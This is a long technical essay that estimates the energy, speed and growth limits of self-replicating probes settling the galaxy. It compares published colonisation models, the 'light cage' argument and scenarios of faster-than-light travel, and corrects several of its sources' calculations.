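A laser beam can accelerate a probe without a barrel, but it wastes energy at low speeds. A perfect mirror accelerated to 0.5c would convert 42 per cent of the laser light that hit it into kinetic energy, but one accelerated to 0.1c would convert only about 10 per cent. Ellery (2022), in *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, prefers beams to fusion rockets for self-copying probes, partly because engines like Daedalus's need hafnium and other materials that are difficult to extract. But Bailer-Jones notes that laser sails can't brake at the target and could carry perhaps a few grams. A magnetic sail could brake the probe, but it would need superconductors,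 and their complicated chemistry was one of Ellery's objections to the other engines.

The kinetic energy of a probe of mass m is (γ − 1)mc². For the 15-ton fusion probe at 0.8c, that is 9 × 10²⁰ joules, well over a year of humanity's energy use. Two probes for each of the 762 million galaxies within reach at that speed take

1.52 × 10⁹ × 9 × 10²⁰ ≈ 1.4 × 10³⁰ joules

The Sun gives off that much in one hour. Since the swarm turns a third of the sunlight into useful power and the launcher delivers half of that, the job takes six hours. The other versions follow in the same way:

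| Braking | Speed | Probes | Energy per probe (J) | Time, 30-gram replicator | Time, 500-ton replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 0.5c | 231 million | 4.9 × 10²⁰ | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 0.8c | 1.52 billion | 9.0 × 10²⁰ | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 0.99c | 165 billion | 3.2 × 10¹⁸ | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
| None | 0.99c | 165 billion | 5.5 × 10¹⁷ | 24 minutes | 754 years |

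The energy per probe is for the 30-gram replicator. The antimatter row includes the energy needed to make the fuel, assuming none is wasted. The last row relies on the expansion of the universe to slow the probes down, which works only for the most distant galaxies.

A 500-ton replicator is 17 million times heavier than a 30-gram one, so the launches would take 11,400 years instead of six hours. That is still short compared with a flight of billions of years, so Armstrong and Sandberg's broader claim that the launches take few resources on a cosmic scale still holds, even though their six-hour figure does not. Launcher efficiency matters much less, since wasting nine tenths of the energy instead of half would only increase six hours to 30.

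There may not be enough uranium to fuel the probes in the fission row. If Mercury has the same share of uranium as primitive meteorites, about 8 parts per billion, probes carrying 30-gram replicators would use up around 40 per cent of the planet's uranium-235. Probes carrying 500-ton replicators would need about 100,000 times as much uranium-235 as all the rocky planets contain.

Magnetic braking would change the result much more than a better launcher would. A 500-ton replicator with a 44-ton magnetic loop has a launch mass of 544 tons, and sending two at 0.5c to every galaxy in the fission row would take about eight hours. The loop would have to work after millions or billions of years in space, and shielding would add to its mass. Keeping the energy requirement low takes either a very light replicator, such as the 30-gram one, or a way to stop a heavy one without rockets.

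Every version also assumes that a probe can stay inert for most of the flight and then start up. A reader of Centauri Dreams objected that radiation would corrupt the stored instructions within thousands of years unless the probe constantly checked and repaired them, which takes power. Another pointed to bacteria that revived after millions of years in ice. That is encouraging for flights between stars, but most intergalactic flights would last at least a hundred times longer.

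### Short hops or long flights

In many models, each new colony sends probes only to its nearest neighbours. Armstrong and Sandberg favour a high fan-out, in which one system sends probes directly to many others, because this saves the time spent on conversion at each stop. In the reference case, reaching a star 1,000 light-years away in 5-light-year hops takes 200 steps of 60 years each, or 12,000 years, compared with 2,000 years for a direct flight.

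Energy is no obstacle to direct flights within the galaxy. About 17 million stars lie within 1,000 light-years. With Armstrong and Sandberg's fusion rocket at 0.5c, a 1 per cent swarm would need about eight seconds to supply the energy to send a 30-gram replicator to every one of them, or four years for 500-ton replicators. The better arguments for hopping are that a short flight leaves less time for something to break, and that the next probe can use what the last one learned.

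Intermediate stops are also useful on the longest journeys. Galaxies contain far more dust than the space between them, so Armstrong and Sandberg concede that launching directly from the Sun to other galaxies may not work, and suggest staging points a few thousand parsecs outside the Milky Way. They also suggest aiming at clusters of galaxies and spreading out from there, which could cut the energy needed by a factor of 100 to 1,000. On flights lasting billions of years, the expansion of the universe gradually slows a probe, and stopping to relaunch restores its speed.

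Sandberg proposes settling nearby systems first and using their resources to launch faster probes to distant targets. In one example, a group initially limited to 0.55c would take 361 years to reach a star 200 light-years away if it launched at once, but 214 years if it gathered resources first. The example assumes the group can use new resources immediately. In the reference case, no neighbouring system is ready before year 60, so the faster probe couldn't arrive before year 260. The strategy makes more sense over thousands of light-years, where a delay of a few decades hardly matters.

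### Slower and lighter probes

A civilisation that isn't in a hurry doesn't need most of this equipment. Voyager 1, which used the gravity of giant planets as a slingshot, is leaving the solar system at 17 kilometres a second and would need 88,000 years to cover 5 light-years. *Von Neumann probes* (Matloff, 2022) considers such slingshots, faster methods and a launch strategy that keeps flights short. According to Centauri Dreams, Matloff thinks an aluminium sail 20 billionths of a metre thick could reach 300 kilometres a second after passing close to the Sun, fast enough to cover a light-year in 1,000 years.

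In Matloff's scheme, each system launches a probe only when another star comes within a light-year, about once every 500,000 years. If the number of settled systems doubles each time, it reaches 68.7 billion after 18 million years. This estimate is too high because it assumes, as such estimates often do, that doubling continues after the nearby stars have run out. The machines travel mainly by riding along with the stars. At 40 kilometres a second, a typical speed for a passing star, they would get about 2,400 light-years from home in 18 million years. A sphere of that radius contains at most 230 million stars.

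Another reader asked why anyone would wait so long for a shorter trip. At 300 kilometres a second, a probe would take 5,000 years to reach a star 5 light-years away. Waiting half a million years for a star to come within a light-year shortens the flight by only 4,000 years. Waiting makes sense only if probes can't survive much more than a thousand years in flight.

Ivliev uses slow probes to explain why we see no signs of other civilisations, and proposes a 10-kilogram probe travelling at 0.01c. Its kinetic energy would be 4.5 × 10¹³ joules, about as much solar energy as a square-kilometre collector at Earth's distance from the Sun receives in nine hours. The probe would cross 100 light-years in 10,000 years.

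Ivliev's estimate leaves out braking. With the Daedalus engine's exhaust speed, the probe would need only 3.5 kilograms of propellant to stop from 0.01c, but nobody knows how to build a fusion engine small enough for the probe. Under Gros's formula, a magnetic sail that could stop it within one light-year would weigh about 1.4 tons. Carrying the sail would raise the launch energy about 140 times, to the amount humanity now uses in only five minutes.

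## Calculating growth when nothing travels faster than light

Growth is exponential inside a star system, but the number of settled systems depends on how far the frontier has moved, so it rises with the cube of time at first and later with the square. In the reference case, the frontier advances at a twelfth of the speed of light and would take 1.2 million years to cross the galaxy.

### Inside one system

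Growth in a star system ends when the machines run out of material, ways to shed heat, or starlight. Starlight sets the firmest limit. The Sun gives off 2.2 billion times as much power as reaches Earth, which is only 31 doublings. Jones, of NASA's Ames Research Center, calculated in *Future Exponential Economic Growth in Space* that an economy already using all the sunlight that reaches Earth would need the Sun's whole output after 779 years of growth at 2.8 per cent a year. If the economy doubled every year, it would reach that point in 31 years.

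Ecologists usually describe growth towards a ceiling with the logistic equation:

dN/dt = gN (1 − N/K)

Here N is the population, g is its growth rate when resources are plentiful, and K is the largest population the system can support. Growth is nearly exponential while N is small, and the growth rate falls to half of g when the system is half full. A population that doubles yearly when resources are plentiful takes just over six years to grow from 10 to 90 per cent of K. A system can therefore count as either empty or full in an estimate that covers thousands of years.

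### The speed of the frontier

The frontier's speed is the length of one hop divided by the time from one launch to the next, including the stop:

frontier speed = d / (d/v + T)

where d is the hop distance, v the probe speed and T the conversion time. Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues (2019), in *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect*, derive this formula for the case where there are always plenty of targets within range. In the reference case it gives 5 / (10 + 50), or 0.083c.

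| Probe speed | Conversion time | Frontier speed | Time to cross 100,000 light-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5c | 50 years | 0.083c | 1.2 million years |
| 0.99c | 50 years | 0.091c | 1.1 million years |
| 0.5c | 25 years | 0.14c | 700,000 years |
| 0.5c | 1,000 years | 0.005c | 20 million years |
| 0.01c | 50 years | 0.009c | 11 million years |

The frontier moves at half the speed of the probes when the hop distance equals v × T, which is 25 light-years in the reference case. Stops take longer than flights on shorter hops, and less time on longer ones. Hops of 50 light-years would raise the frontier speed to 0.33c, and a converted system has ample energy for them. The reference case is therefore fairly slow for probes travelling at 0.5c, which is the upper limit on the frontier's speed.

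Hop distance differs from range, the farthest a probe can travel. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues scattered points at random in a box and checked which ones a chain of hops could connect. Nearly all the points joined into one network only when the range reached the average distance to a point's fourth-nearest neighbour. At the reference density, that distance is about 6 light-years. Probes with a range of 5 light-years would leave many stars cut off, so the 5 light-years in the reference case has to mean a typical hop.

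### From the cube to the square

Growth is cubic only while the settled region is a sphere, and the Milky Way's disc is just 1,000 light-years or so thick. Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, points out that growth slows to the square of time once the sphere fills this thickness, which at his frontier speed of 0.05c happens after 10,000 years. In the reference case it happens after 6,000 years, when the frontier is 500 light-years from home and has enclosed 2.1 million stars. From then on, for a starting point midway through the disc, the number is

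N = nπh (r² − h²/12)

where n is the star density, h the disc's thickness and r the distance to the frontier. After 60,000 years this gives 310 million stars. The cubic formula would give 2.1 billion, nearly seven times too many.

| Stage | Years in the reference case | Growth law | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home system | Before the first launch | Exponential | 69%, if machines double yearly |
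| Sphere | 60 to 6,000 | Cube of time | 5%, falling to 0.05% |
| Disc | 6,000 to about 1 million | Square of time | 0.05%, falling to 0.0002% |

The growth rates in the table are continuous, so yearly doubling appears as 69 per cent. The star counts assume the same density everywhere, which is too low towards the galaxy's centre and too high near its edge. Between galaxies, the civilisation would again grow with the cube of time until cosmic expansion put the remaining galaxies out of reach.

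### Why steady percentage growth can't last

If a quantity grows as t³, it increases by 3t² per unit of time. Dividing one by the other gives its relative growth rate:

3t² / t³ = 3/t

The percentage growth rate at a given time does not depend on the frontier's speed, although a faster frontier encloses more stars. The rate is 3 per cent a year after 100 years and 0.3 per cent a year after 1,000 years. Once the number of enclosed stars grows with the square of time, the rate is about 2/t, where t is the number of years since expansion began.

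Suppose a civilisation has filled one star system and wants its total power to keep growing by 3 per cent a year. Even if its frontier moves at the speed of light, after 100 years its demand is growing faster, in percentage terms, than the volume it has settled. At that point it needs only 20 of the 17,000 stars within reach, but after about 480 years it needs more than the 1.8 million stars it could have reached by then.

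| Growth in demand | Demand grows faster than the frontier's volume after | Demand exceeds all stars within reach at light speed after |
|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 300 years | 1,740 years |
| 2% a year | 150 years | 790 years |
| 3% a year | 100 years | 480 years |
| 10% a year | 30 years | 96 years |
| Doubling every year | 4.3 years | The limit applies from the first hop |

The reference frontier moves at one-twelfth the speed of light and never encloses enough stars to support 3 per cent annual growth. It comes closest in year 100, when it has enclosed about 10 stars and the civilisation would need 20. The fastest growth it could support, even briefly, is about 2.3 per cent a year. For a frontier moving at the speed of light, the limit is 28 per cent, so even then a population that doubled every year would outgrow its supply of stars.

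These dates hardly depend on the star density. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues use 0.0023 stars per cubic light-year, a little over half the reference value, which brings the 480-year limit forward by only about 20 years. *Limiting Factors* (Alpini, 2017) gives the density near the Sun as 280 stars per cubic light-year, although the star count in the same sentence implies 280 cubic light-years per star. Even this error, which overstates the density by a factor of 78,000, would delay the limit only to about year 900.

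Jones concludes that spreading into the galaxy would let exponential growth continue, but the expansion described in the same paper is far too slow to sustain that growth. Its slowest ships travel at 0.01c between stars 10 light-years apart, and each colony takes 500 years to launch the next ship. The first ship arrives after 1,000 years, by which time demand growing at 2.8 per cent a year would have increased about a trillionfold.

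Better technology could offset the slowdown for a while. Today's chips use about 30 million times the minimum energy for erasing a bit, so closing that gap would provide 25 doublings of computation without any new stars. That would sustain growth of 3 per cent a year for about 570 years, or yearly doubling for 25. Reversible computers might extend these periods, but errors would eventually limit those machines too. Exponential growth could continue only if the frontier had no speed limit, which is why faster-than-light travel would change these estimates so much.

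### The light cage

Some writers have concluded that this mismatch would destroy an expanding civilisation. von Hoerner (1975), in *Population Explosion and Interstellar Expansion*, made an early version of the calculation and credited the idea to the radio astronomer Frank Drake. Suppose a population grows by 2 per cent a year and spreads out just fast enough to keep its density constant. The radius of its territory must then grow by two thirds of a per cent a year. At 150 light-years, that means moving outward at the speed of light. In general the limiting radius is

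R = 3v / g

where v is the fastest possible frontier speed and g is the growth rate.

Von Hoerner estimated that the population would reach this limit after 500 years, having filled 30,000 habitable planets. That planet count is too high because it assumes the sphere contains 500,000 stars, which is actually its volume in cubic parsecs. At the density given, 0.06 stars per cubic parsec, the sphere holds only about 31,000 stars. If 6 per cent of them have a habitable planet, as von Hoerner assumed, settlers would fill all 1,900 planets in about 380 years. The 500-year estimate happens to be about right for machines that can use every star.

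In 2002 the engineer Colin McInnes called the limiting radius the "light cage". According to Wiley's account, McInnes started with a sphere the size of Earth and a growth rate of 1 per cent a year. The population then reaches the cage, at a radius of 300 light-years, after 8,000 years. Crowding is unavoidable from that point, and McInnes argued that the whole society would collapse, perhaps leaving too few resources for another attempt. Wiley recalculated the cage for a more realistic frontier speed of 0.05c and got a radius of 15 light-years, which the population reaches after 7,000 years.

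McInnes's dates are doubtful because the model treats empty space as usable. A sphere that starts at the size of Earth and grows this way takes 6,800 of the 8,000 years to reach a radius of 5 light-years. If humanity's energy use grew at 1 per cent a year, it would need all of the Sun's output after about 3,000 years, so it would run short of starlight in the Solar System thousands of years before anyone reached the cage.

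By this argument, growth has to slow down, but the population need not collapse. McInnes accepted that it could switch to logistic growth and level off. McInnes also described a civilisation that grows exponentially at its frontier and limits its numbers everywhere else, which could fill the galaxy in a few million years. Machines might need only a rule against building a copy unless there is unused starlight to run it. Whether they would all follow the rule depends on their goals and on how well anyone can enforce it.

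Wiley also doubts that a collapse in one system would spread to others. In his example, a system launches one ship with 200 colonists every 20 years and divides them among four neighbours, so each receives 50 people per 20 years, too few to overcrowd a planet. These numbers don't apply to machines, since one converted system could launch a thousand probes a second. But a full system would have no spare starlight, so new arrivals could multiply only by taking some from the machines already there.

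### Models built for living settlers

Estimates of the time needed to fill the galaxy range from less than a million years to more than the galaxy's age. The longest estimates come from models in which people, or creatures like them, move when their planets become crowded.

*Galactic Civilizations* (Newman and Sagan, 1978), the report version of a paper published in 1981, uses equations from ecology. Each planet's population follows the logistic equation, emigration increases with crowding, and settlers spread by diffusion, like muskrats that wander off in random directions to find a mate. Newman and Sagan concluded that the nearest civilisation's frontier would reach Earth only if its period of settlement lasted more than 30 million years, or 13 billion years with zero population growth. Those times are for reaching Earth alone. Drake later summarised their result for the entire galaxy as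 roughly the galaxy's age.

Random movement is slow because k hops in random directions end only about √k hop lengths from the starting point. Reaching a star 1,000 light-years away takes 200 hops of 5 light-years in a straight line, but about 40,000 in random directions. In the reference case, the straight route takes 12,000 years and the random one about 2.4 million.

In Newman and Sagan's main model, the frontier moves faster when populations grow faster. They assumed slow growth because they thought any lasting society must control its numbers, and their result depends largely on that assumption. In the 1970s Eric Jones (not the Jones at NASA) also assumed that only crowded planets send out ships, but he let populations grow faster. According to Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, his simulated frontier moved at 6 per cent of the ships' speed. With ships travelling at 0.1c, it would fill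 the galaxy in roughly ten million years. Newman and Sagan's equations could reproduce his result, so the dispute was mostly about which growth rate to use.

Newman and Sagan's frontier moves slowly because they assume that settlers wander and that their populations grow slowly. Neither assumption suits machines, since a probe can head for an empty star and replicators that double every year fill a system in decades. Overcrowding is a questionable motive even for people, since emigration between stars could hardly reduce it at home.

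*The Fermi Paradox* (Landis, 1998) models settlement with percolation theory, which was developed to explain how liquids seep through porous materials. Each new colony has about five neighbours within reach and a one in three chance of ever sending out settlers. Colonies that never send settlers can surround those that do, so the expansion either stops or continues around regions that stay empty. The model therefore gives no time for filling the whole galaxy.

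Wiley made two changes to simulations of this kind. In one, colonies die after a time, which opens gaps in the barrier. In the other, colonies occasionally switch between expanding and not expanding. Either change let a blocked expansion restart, and Wiley argues that any chance of switching, however small, eventually opens every region.

Giving the probes a longer range weakens Landis's result even more. About 17 stars lie within 10 light-years of a typical star at the reference density. If each has an independent one in three chance of sending out probes, the chance that none does is about one in a thousand. But copies of one machine might not behave independently. If they all run the same program, they may all continue or all stop, and percolation theory doesn't describe either case.

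Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues include another obstacle for living settlers, which they call the Aurora effect after a novel by Kim Stanley Robinson about a world that looks habitable but can't be settled. If only a fraction f of systems is suitable, the frontier can advance freely by hopping only when

f × n × d³ > 0.88

where n is the star density and d the probe's range. At their density and a range of 10 light-years, at least 38 per cent of systems must be suitable. With a range of 100 light-years, one in 2,600 is enough. Habitability matters much less to machines, though they still need metal, and Ellery expects them to seek out metal-rich systems.

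### Models built for machines

Tipler's 1980 argument used self-replicating probes. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues report that he and Hart both estimated about 650,000 years for crossing the galaxy at speeds well below that of light. Crossing 100,000 light-years in that time requires an average speed of about 0.15c, which leaves little time for stops unless the probes travel much faster than that. Newman and Sagan accused Hart of confusing the speed of the ships with the speed of the frontier, a mistake that would make the frontier six times too fast in the reference case. Wiley quotes a range of 4 million to 300 million years for filling the galaxy, taken from the work of Hart, Tipler and Eric Jones.

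Wiley's own contribution is mainly an argument about which models apply. People might send robots to explore and follow much later, so estimates of human expansion need separate speeds for exploration and settlement. In a civilisation of computers, the machines that build the next probes are also the new population, so it could explore and settle at the same time, and a single conversion time covers both.

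Wiley also considers Chyba and Hand's suggestion that copying errors could produce probes that prey on the others and stop the expansion. A predator has to pause and copy itself too, so it moves no faster than its prey. If one appears east of the starting point, it can't catch the probes heading west. But it can keep the original probes out of the region behind it, and enough predators on all sides could enclose them.

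Nicholson and Forgan (2013), in *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales*, simulated probes spreading through a box of 200,000 stars. The probes start at about 9 kilometres a second and make a copy during each flight. Some use their engines to stop at each star and set off again, while others fly past without stopping and use the star's gravity to gain speed. For the probes that stop, copying cut the time to visit every star from about 10 billion years to between 5 and 10 million years. For those that fly past, it cut the time from 100 million years to about one million.

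They extrapolated from these results to about 100 million years for the whole galaxy with engines and 10 million with slingshots. The engine figure can't be right, because a probe at 9 kilometres a second needs 3.3 billion years to travel 100,000 light-years. They extended a trend in the number of stars without checking it against the distance. The slingshot figure is possible only if the probes spend nearly the whole journey at about 0.01c, their top speed.

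The slingshot result also depends on the probes building copies without stopping. Nicholson and Forgan assume that the probes collect their material from interstellar space. At a typical density of one atom per cubic centimetre, a one-square-metre scoop would gather less than a tenth of a gram over 5 light-years, nearly all of it hydrogen and helium. A probe that has to stop to mine an asteroid loses the speed it gained from slingshots. The probes with engines could stop for 1,000 years at each star with little effect on the result, because each flight takes about 100,000 years.

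In the largest box, reaching the last 1 per cent of the stars increased the total time by about 40 per cent for the probes with engines and nearly tripled it for the slingshot probes. This happened because each star was reserved for the first probe to claim it, even if another was much closer. The simulated probes also learned of every claim instantly, which real ones couldn't. A civilisation with plenty of energy could avoid the problem by sending several probes to each star and accepting some duplication. Any estimate of filling time should still specify whether it covers 99 per cent of the stars or all of them.

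Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues designed their model to avoid assumptions about the settlers' motives, so much of it also applies to machines. Their main addition is the motion of stars, which near the Sun drift at about 30 kilometres a second relative to each other, with the fastest travelling at about 100. Even if a probe can hardly leave its own system, passing stars will eventually come within its range, and fast stars will carry the machines onward. This limits the crossing time to about 300 million years, whatever the probes' speed or range.

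They then check whether the region behind the frontier has time to fill. Reaching 100 billion systems takes about 36 doublings, so the galaxy's ten billion years would be too short only if each doubling took more than 270 million years. Counting doublings is valid here because they calculated the crossing time separately.

| Model | Time | Assumption that matters most | Does it suit machines? |
|---|---|---|---|
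| Hart and Tipler | 650,000 years to cross | Short stops between flights | Yes, with a realistic conversion time |
| Eric Jones | About 10 million years to fill | Fast population growth on crowded planets | Only the general method |
| Newman and Sagan | 30 million to 13 billion years to reach Earth | Slow growth and undirected spread | No |
| Landis | Some regions never fill | Short range and permanent refusals | Only if copies choose independently |
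| Wiley | 4 to 300 million years, from earlier work | Exploration and settlement happen together | Yes |
| Nicholson and Forgan, engines | 100 million years, but at least 3.3 billion at the stated speed | Probes as slow as today's spacecraft | Yes, for very slow probes |
| Nicholson and Forgan, slingshots | 10 million years | Copying without stopping | No |
| Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues | At most 300 million years to cross | Stars carry settlers along | Yes, as an upper limit |
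| Reference case | 1.2 million years to cross | 50-year conversion time | Yes |

### Systems that fail behind the frontier

All the growth formulas above assume that a settled system stays settled. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues also consider systems that eventually stop launching probes, whether through disaster, exhaustion or a change of culture. If a system settles a new one every T₁ years on average and lasts T₂ years, the share of suitable systems that are occupied levels off at

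X = 1 − T₁/T₂

If T₂ is shorter than T₁, systems die before they can replace themselves and the population disappears. In the reference case, T₁ is 60 years, the time it takes to send a probe to a dead neighbour and convert that system again. Systems that last 1,000 years would then keep 94 per cent of the region occupied, and systems that last 10,000 years would keep 99.4 per cent.

The formula assumes that settlers launch one ship at a time. A converted system that can launch thousands of probes in its first hour replaces itself many times over, so the frontier would keep moving even if every system failed within a day of being converted. In that case, working machines would occupy only a thin shell at the frontier, and the number of working systems would grow with the square of time for as long as the shell remained spherical. Counting every star the frontier has passed would then greatly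 overstate the civilisation's power.

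## How faster-than-light travel would change the growth

The formulas for growth between stars assume that nothing travels faster than light. The estimates here drop that assumption without considering whether any method of faster travel exists. If the machines travelled at a fixed speed faster than light, growth would still be cubic, and probes that hop between neighbouring stars would gain almost nothing. If travel were instant over any distance, growth would become exponential again, and the machines could fill the Milky Way in 200 to 1,900 years. If they first had to carry a gate to each destination at less than the speed of light, the frontier could never advance faster than light, but converting each system might take much less time.

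### A finite speed above light

The number of stars inside the frontier rises with the cube of the frontier's speed as well as the cube of time. If the home system sends a probe directly to every star, probes travelling at the speed of light reach about 1,070 stars in 40 years at the reference density, while probes travelling ten times as fast reach about 1.07 million. This thousandfold advantage shrinks to a factor of 100 once both frontiers are wider than the galactic disc is thick.

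Probes that hop from star to star gain much less, because each new system still needs 50 years before it can launch anything. The table gives the frontier's speed in light-years per year for two hop lengths.

| Probe speed | Hops of 5 light-years | Hops of 500 light-years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5c | 0.083 | 0.48 |
| c | 0.091 | 0.91 |
| 10c | 0.099 | 5 |
| 100c | 0.1 | 9.1 |
| Infinite | 0.1 | 10 |

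With hops of 5 light-years, even infinite speed would only shorten the crossing of the galaxy from 1.2 million years to 1 million. Increasing probe speed 20-fold, from 0.5c to 10c, makes the frontier advance only 1.2 times faster.

Settlers that take longer to colonise each planet would gain even less from faster-than-light travel. *Exploring Fermi's Paradox using an Intragalactic Colonization Model* (2024) assumes 40-year flights between planets 4 light-years apart and 1,000 years to colonise each one. Cutting the flight time to zero would make that frontier advance only 4 per cent faster.

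### Instant travel

If travel is instant, every empty star is as good as next door, so systems deep inside the settled region never run out of targets. If each system founds F new ones in every conversion time T, the number after time t is

N = (1 + F)^(t/T)

Faster-than-light travel would let the number of settled stars keep doubling at each step until the stars run out, which the speed of light otherwise rules out after the first dozen or so steps.

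The last row of the table uses a figure from *FTL travel summary*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI. The post cites an analysis that gives a 99 per cent probability that the whole universe has at least 251 times the volume of the observable part. All times in the table are whole numbers of 50-year generations.

| Region | Stars | Doublings | Time, one new system each | Time, 1,000 new systems each |
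|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milky Way | 2.5 × 10¹¹ | 38 | 1,900 years | 200 years |
| Observable universe | 5 × 10²² | 76 | 3,800 years | 400 years |
| 251 times the observable universe | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 84 | 4,200 years | 450 years |

Light takes about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way. With instant travel, the total time depends much more on the conversion time than on the number of stars, since twice as many stars add only one doubling. If each system founds one new system per generation, converting the galaxy takes 950 to 3,800 years with a conversion time of 25 to 100 years, and 38,000 years with a conversion time of 1,000 years.

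Fan-out could be far higher than 1,000. A 1 per cent swarm that launches a thousand probes a second would take eight years to send one to every star in the galaxy. The probes would convert every star system within 60 years of the first launch. This assumes that sending a probe faster than light takes no more energy than sending one at half the speed of light, and nobody knows whether that is true.

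These times also assume that no two probes pick the same star. If each system sends one probe per generation to a random star, more and more probes arrive at stars that are already occupied. Near the end, each generation misses 37 per cent of the stars that are still empty, and filling the galaxy takes about 64 generations (3,200 years) instead of 38. Instant signals would prevent this, because every system could check the same list of claimed stars, as in Nicholson and Forgan's simulation.

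Instant travel would also let a civilisation keep growing by a steady percentage for longer. If each system founded four others per generation, the civilisation could grow by 3 per cent a year, which would use up the galaxy after about 875 years and the observable universe after 1,740. Yearly doubling would still be impossible, because each system would have to found about 10¹⁵ others per generation, thousands of times the number of stars in the galaxy.

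These figures roughly hold if travel across the region takes much less than one conversion time. That requires well over 2,000 times the speed of light for the galaxy and about a billion times for the observable universe. *FTL travel summary* argues that any speed above light would be enough. If a probe at twice the speed of light could also travel into the past, it could keep making such trips until it had enough time to reach any destination by any date. The argument fails if a law of nature allows faster-than-light travel but forbids trips into the past, in which case growth at a finite speed stays cubic.

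### Kurzweil's 300 years

The inventor Kurzweil (2002) made an early estimate of the effect in *The Intelligent Universe*. If nothing can travel faster than light, intelligence will spread slowly once it has filled the solar system. If faster travel is possible, which Kurzweil stresses is a conjecture, intelligence could fill the whole universe within 300 years. A later book by Kurzweil shortens this to before the end of the 22nd century, on the same condition.

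Kurzweil gets the 300 years from a trend in computing. He assumes that capacity grows at least a thousandfold every decade, which would multiply it by 10⁹⁰ in 300 years, and compares this with Lloyd's estimate that the universe could hold about 10⁹⁰ bits. The comparison doesn't work, because the first number is a growth factor and the second is an amount of memory. More importantly, we can't tell from a trend in computing how long it takes to turn a star system into machines.

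Kurzweil's 300-year estimate is less far-fetched than his argument for it. He expects expansion beyond the solar system to begin within 200 years, which leaves 100 years, or two conversion times in the reference case. Two generations would be enough to fill the observable universe if every system sent probes to about 220 billion others. Launching a thousand probes a second would add seven years to each generation. So 300 years is close to the shortest time possible even with instant travel, and it leaves almost no time for a slow start.

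### Gates that start out slower than light

Several proposed methods would need preparation along the route, so the first trip couldn't be faster than light. A warp bubble is a region of distorted space that would carry a ship along with it. Everett and Roman, in *A Superluminal Subway*, explain that the crew couldn't create or steer the bubble, because no signal from the ship can reach the bubble's front edge. Someone would have to prepare the route beforehand, and a ship could then board the bubble. *Warp drive basics* (2021) reaches the same conclusion.

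Everett and Roman also analyse the Krasnikov tube, a path of altered space that a ship would lay down on its way out. The outward trip takes at least as long as light would, but the ship could arrive home almost immediately after it left, by clocks on Earth. They imagine a network of tubes working like an interstellar subway, with instant communication between stations.

The number of stations in such a network can grow only with the cube of outside time, and later the square, because the frontier still moves slower than light. But a gate that worked in both directions would remove most of the conversion time. If the builders of a 1 per cent swarm of 28-gram collectors sent a millionth of its mass, about 12 billion tons, through the gate as finished machines, they would need only 20 doublings to build another swarm of the same size, compared with 45 from a 443-ton seed.

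A probe that took on fuel and spare parts through its gate might be able to leave for the next star at once, without waiting for conversion. In the reference case, that would raise the frontier's speed from 0.083c to nearly 0.5c and cut the time to cross the galaxy from 1.2 million years to about 200,000. A single Krasnikov tube wouldn't allow this, since it speeds up travel only towards home.

Suppose a ship carries one mouth of a wormhole, a tunnel between two distant places, to Vega, 25 light-years away, while the other mouth stays on Earth. At 99.995 per cent of the speed of light, the trip takes 25 years by Earth's calendar but only three months on board, because the ship's clocks run slow by a factor of 100. According to *Hyperfast Interstellar Travel in General Relativity*, clocks on Earth seen through the tunnel stay in step with the ship's. People on Earth could therefore step through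 to Vega three months after the launch.

| Probe speed | Light-years per year, outside calendar | Light-years per year, home clock through the wormhole |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5c | 0.5 | 0.58 |
| 0.8c | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| 0.99c | 0.99 | 7 |
| 0.99995c | 1 | 100 |

If the probe kept accelerating, the distance it covered would rise exponentially with time on board. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (Reiss and Feng, 2025) quotes Carl Sagan's calculation for a ship that accelerates at 1 g. The ship would reach the centre of the galaxy after 21 years on board and the Andromeda galaxy, nearly a hundred times farther away, after 28.

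No known material could survive such a trip. On the way to the galactic centre, γ would reach about 13,000. By Sandberg's formula, interstellar gas would then heat the front of the ship about four million times as strongly as at 0.99c. The machines would also have to keep moving the far mouths outward. Bringing one back could turn the wormhole into a time machine, as *Lectures on Faster-than-Light Travel and Time Travel* (2019) explains.

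A growth estimate that includes wormholes has to specify whose clock it uses. The home system may gain access to thousands of stars within a few years of its own time, but a rival 1,000 light-years away still has at least 1,000 years before the first probe arrives.

### Farther galaxies and closer coordination

Because the universe is expanding, even a probe travelling at almost the speed of light can get at most about a third of the way to the edge of the observable universe. Sandberg finds that the distance a probe can reach is proportional to its speed, provided it keeps restoring that speed. If the same rule holds above the speed of light, a probe at slightly more than 3c could eventually reach everything we can now observe. At 10c, it would reach the edge in five to six billion years.

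Gates can't extend this limit, because the machines have to deliver them slower than light. But a gate already in place in a distant galaxy might keep that galaxy connected after cosmic expansion has made ordinary contact impossible.

Faster signals could also keep a large civilisation united. Sandberg warns that nobody can enforce an agreement over great distances, so bad rules set at the start could waste enormous resources. *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence* compares message delays with the speed of thought. When human messages took months to arrive, the delay was more than a billion times as long as a basic step of thought, and languages and cultures diverged. For chips that perform a billion steps a second, a message over 5 light-years arrives after 1.6 × 10¹⁷ steps, so the delay is more than a hundred million times as long by this measure. Instant signals would remove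 this delay, but they would also let a faulty instruction reach every system before anyone noticed the fault.

Reiss and Feng suggest a way to keep a civilisation synchronised using only known physics. The whole civilisation would live on ships so fast that their clocks ran 10,000 times slower than the galaxy's. Crossing the Milky Way, which they take to be 87,400 light-years wide, would then feel like less than nine years. The plan is meant for people, who have limited lifespans, but machines could get the same result without moving by running their processors 10,000 times slower. Either way, the civilisation would grow no faster by outside clocks, and any rival would have 10,000 years to develop for each year that passed inside it.

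### Head starts and delays

If nothing can travel faster than light, distance protects civilisations that start expanding late. If two civilisations are 10,000 light-years apart and one starts 1,000 years before the other, the earlier one gets only 83 light-years ahead when both expand at the reference-case speed, and they meet about 42 light-years from the halfway point. With instant travel and one new system founded by each existing system per generation, the same head start gives the earlier civilisation 20 doublings, and so a million times as many systems. If each system founds 1,000 others, the earlier civilisation fills the galaxy 800 years before the other one starts.

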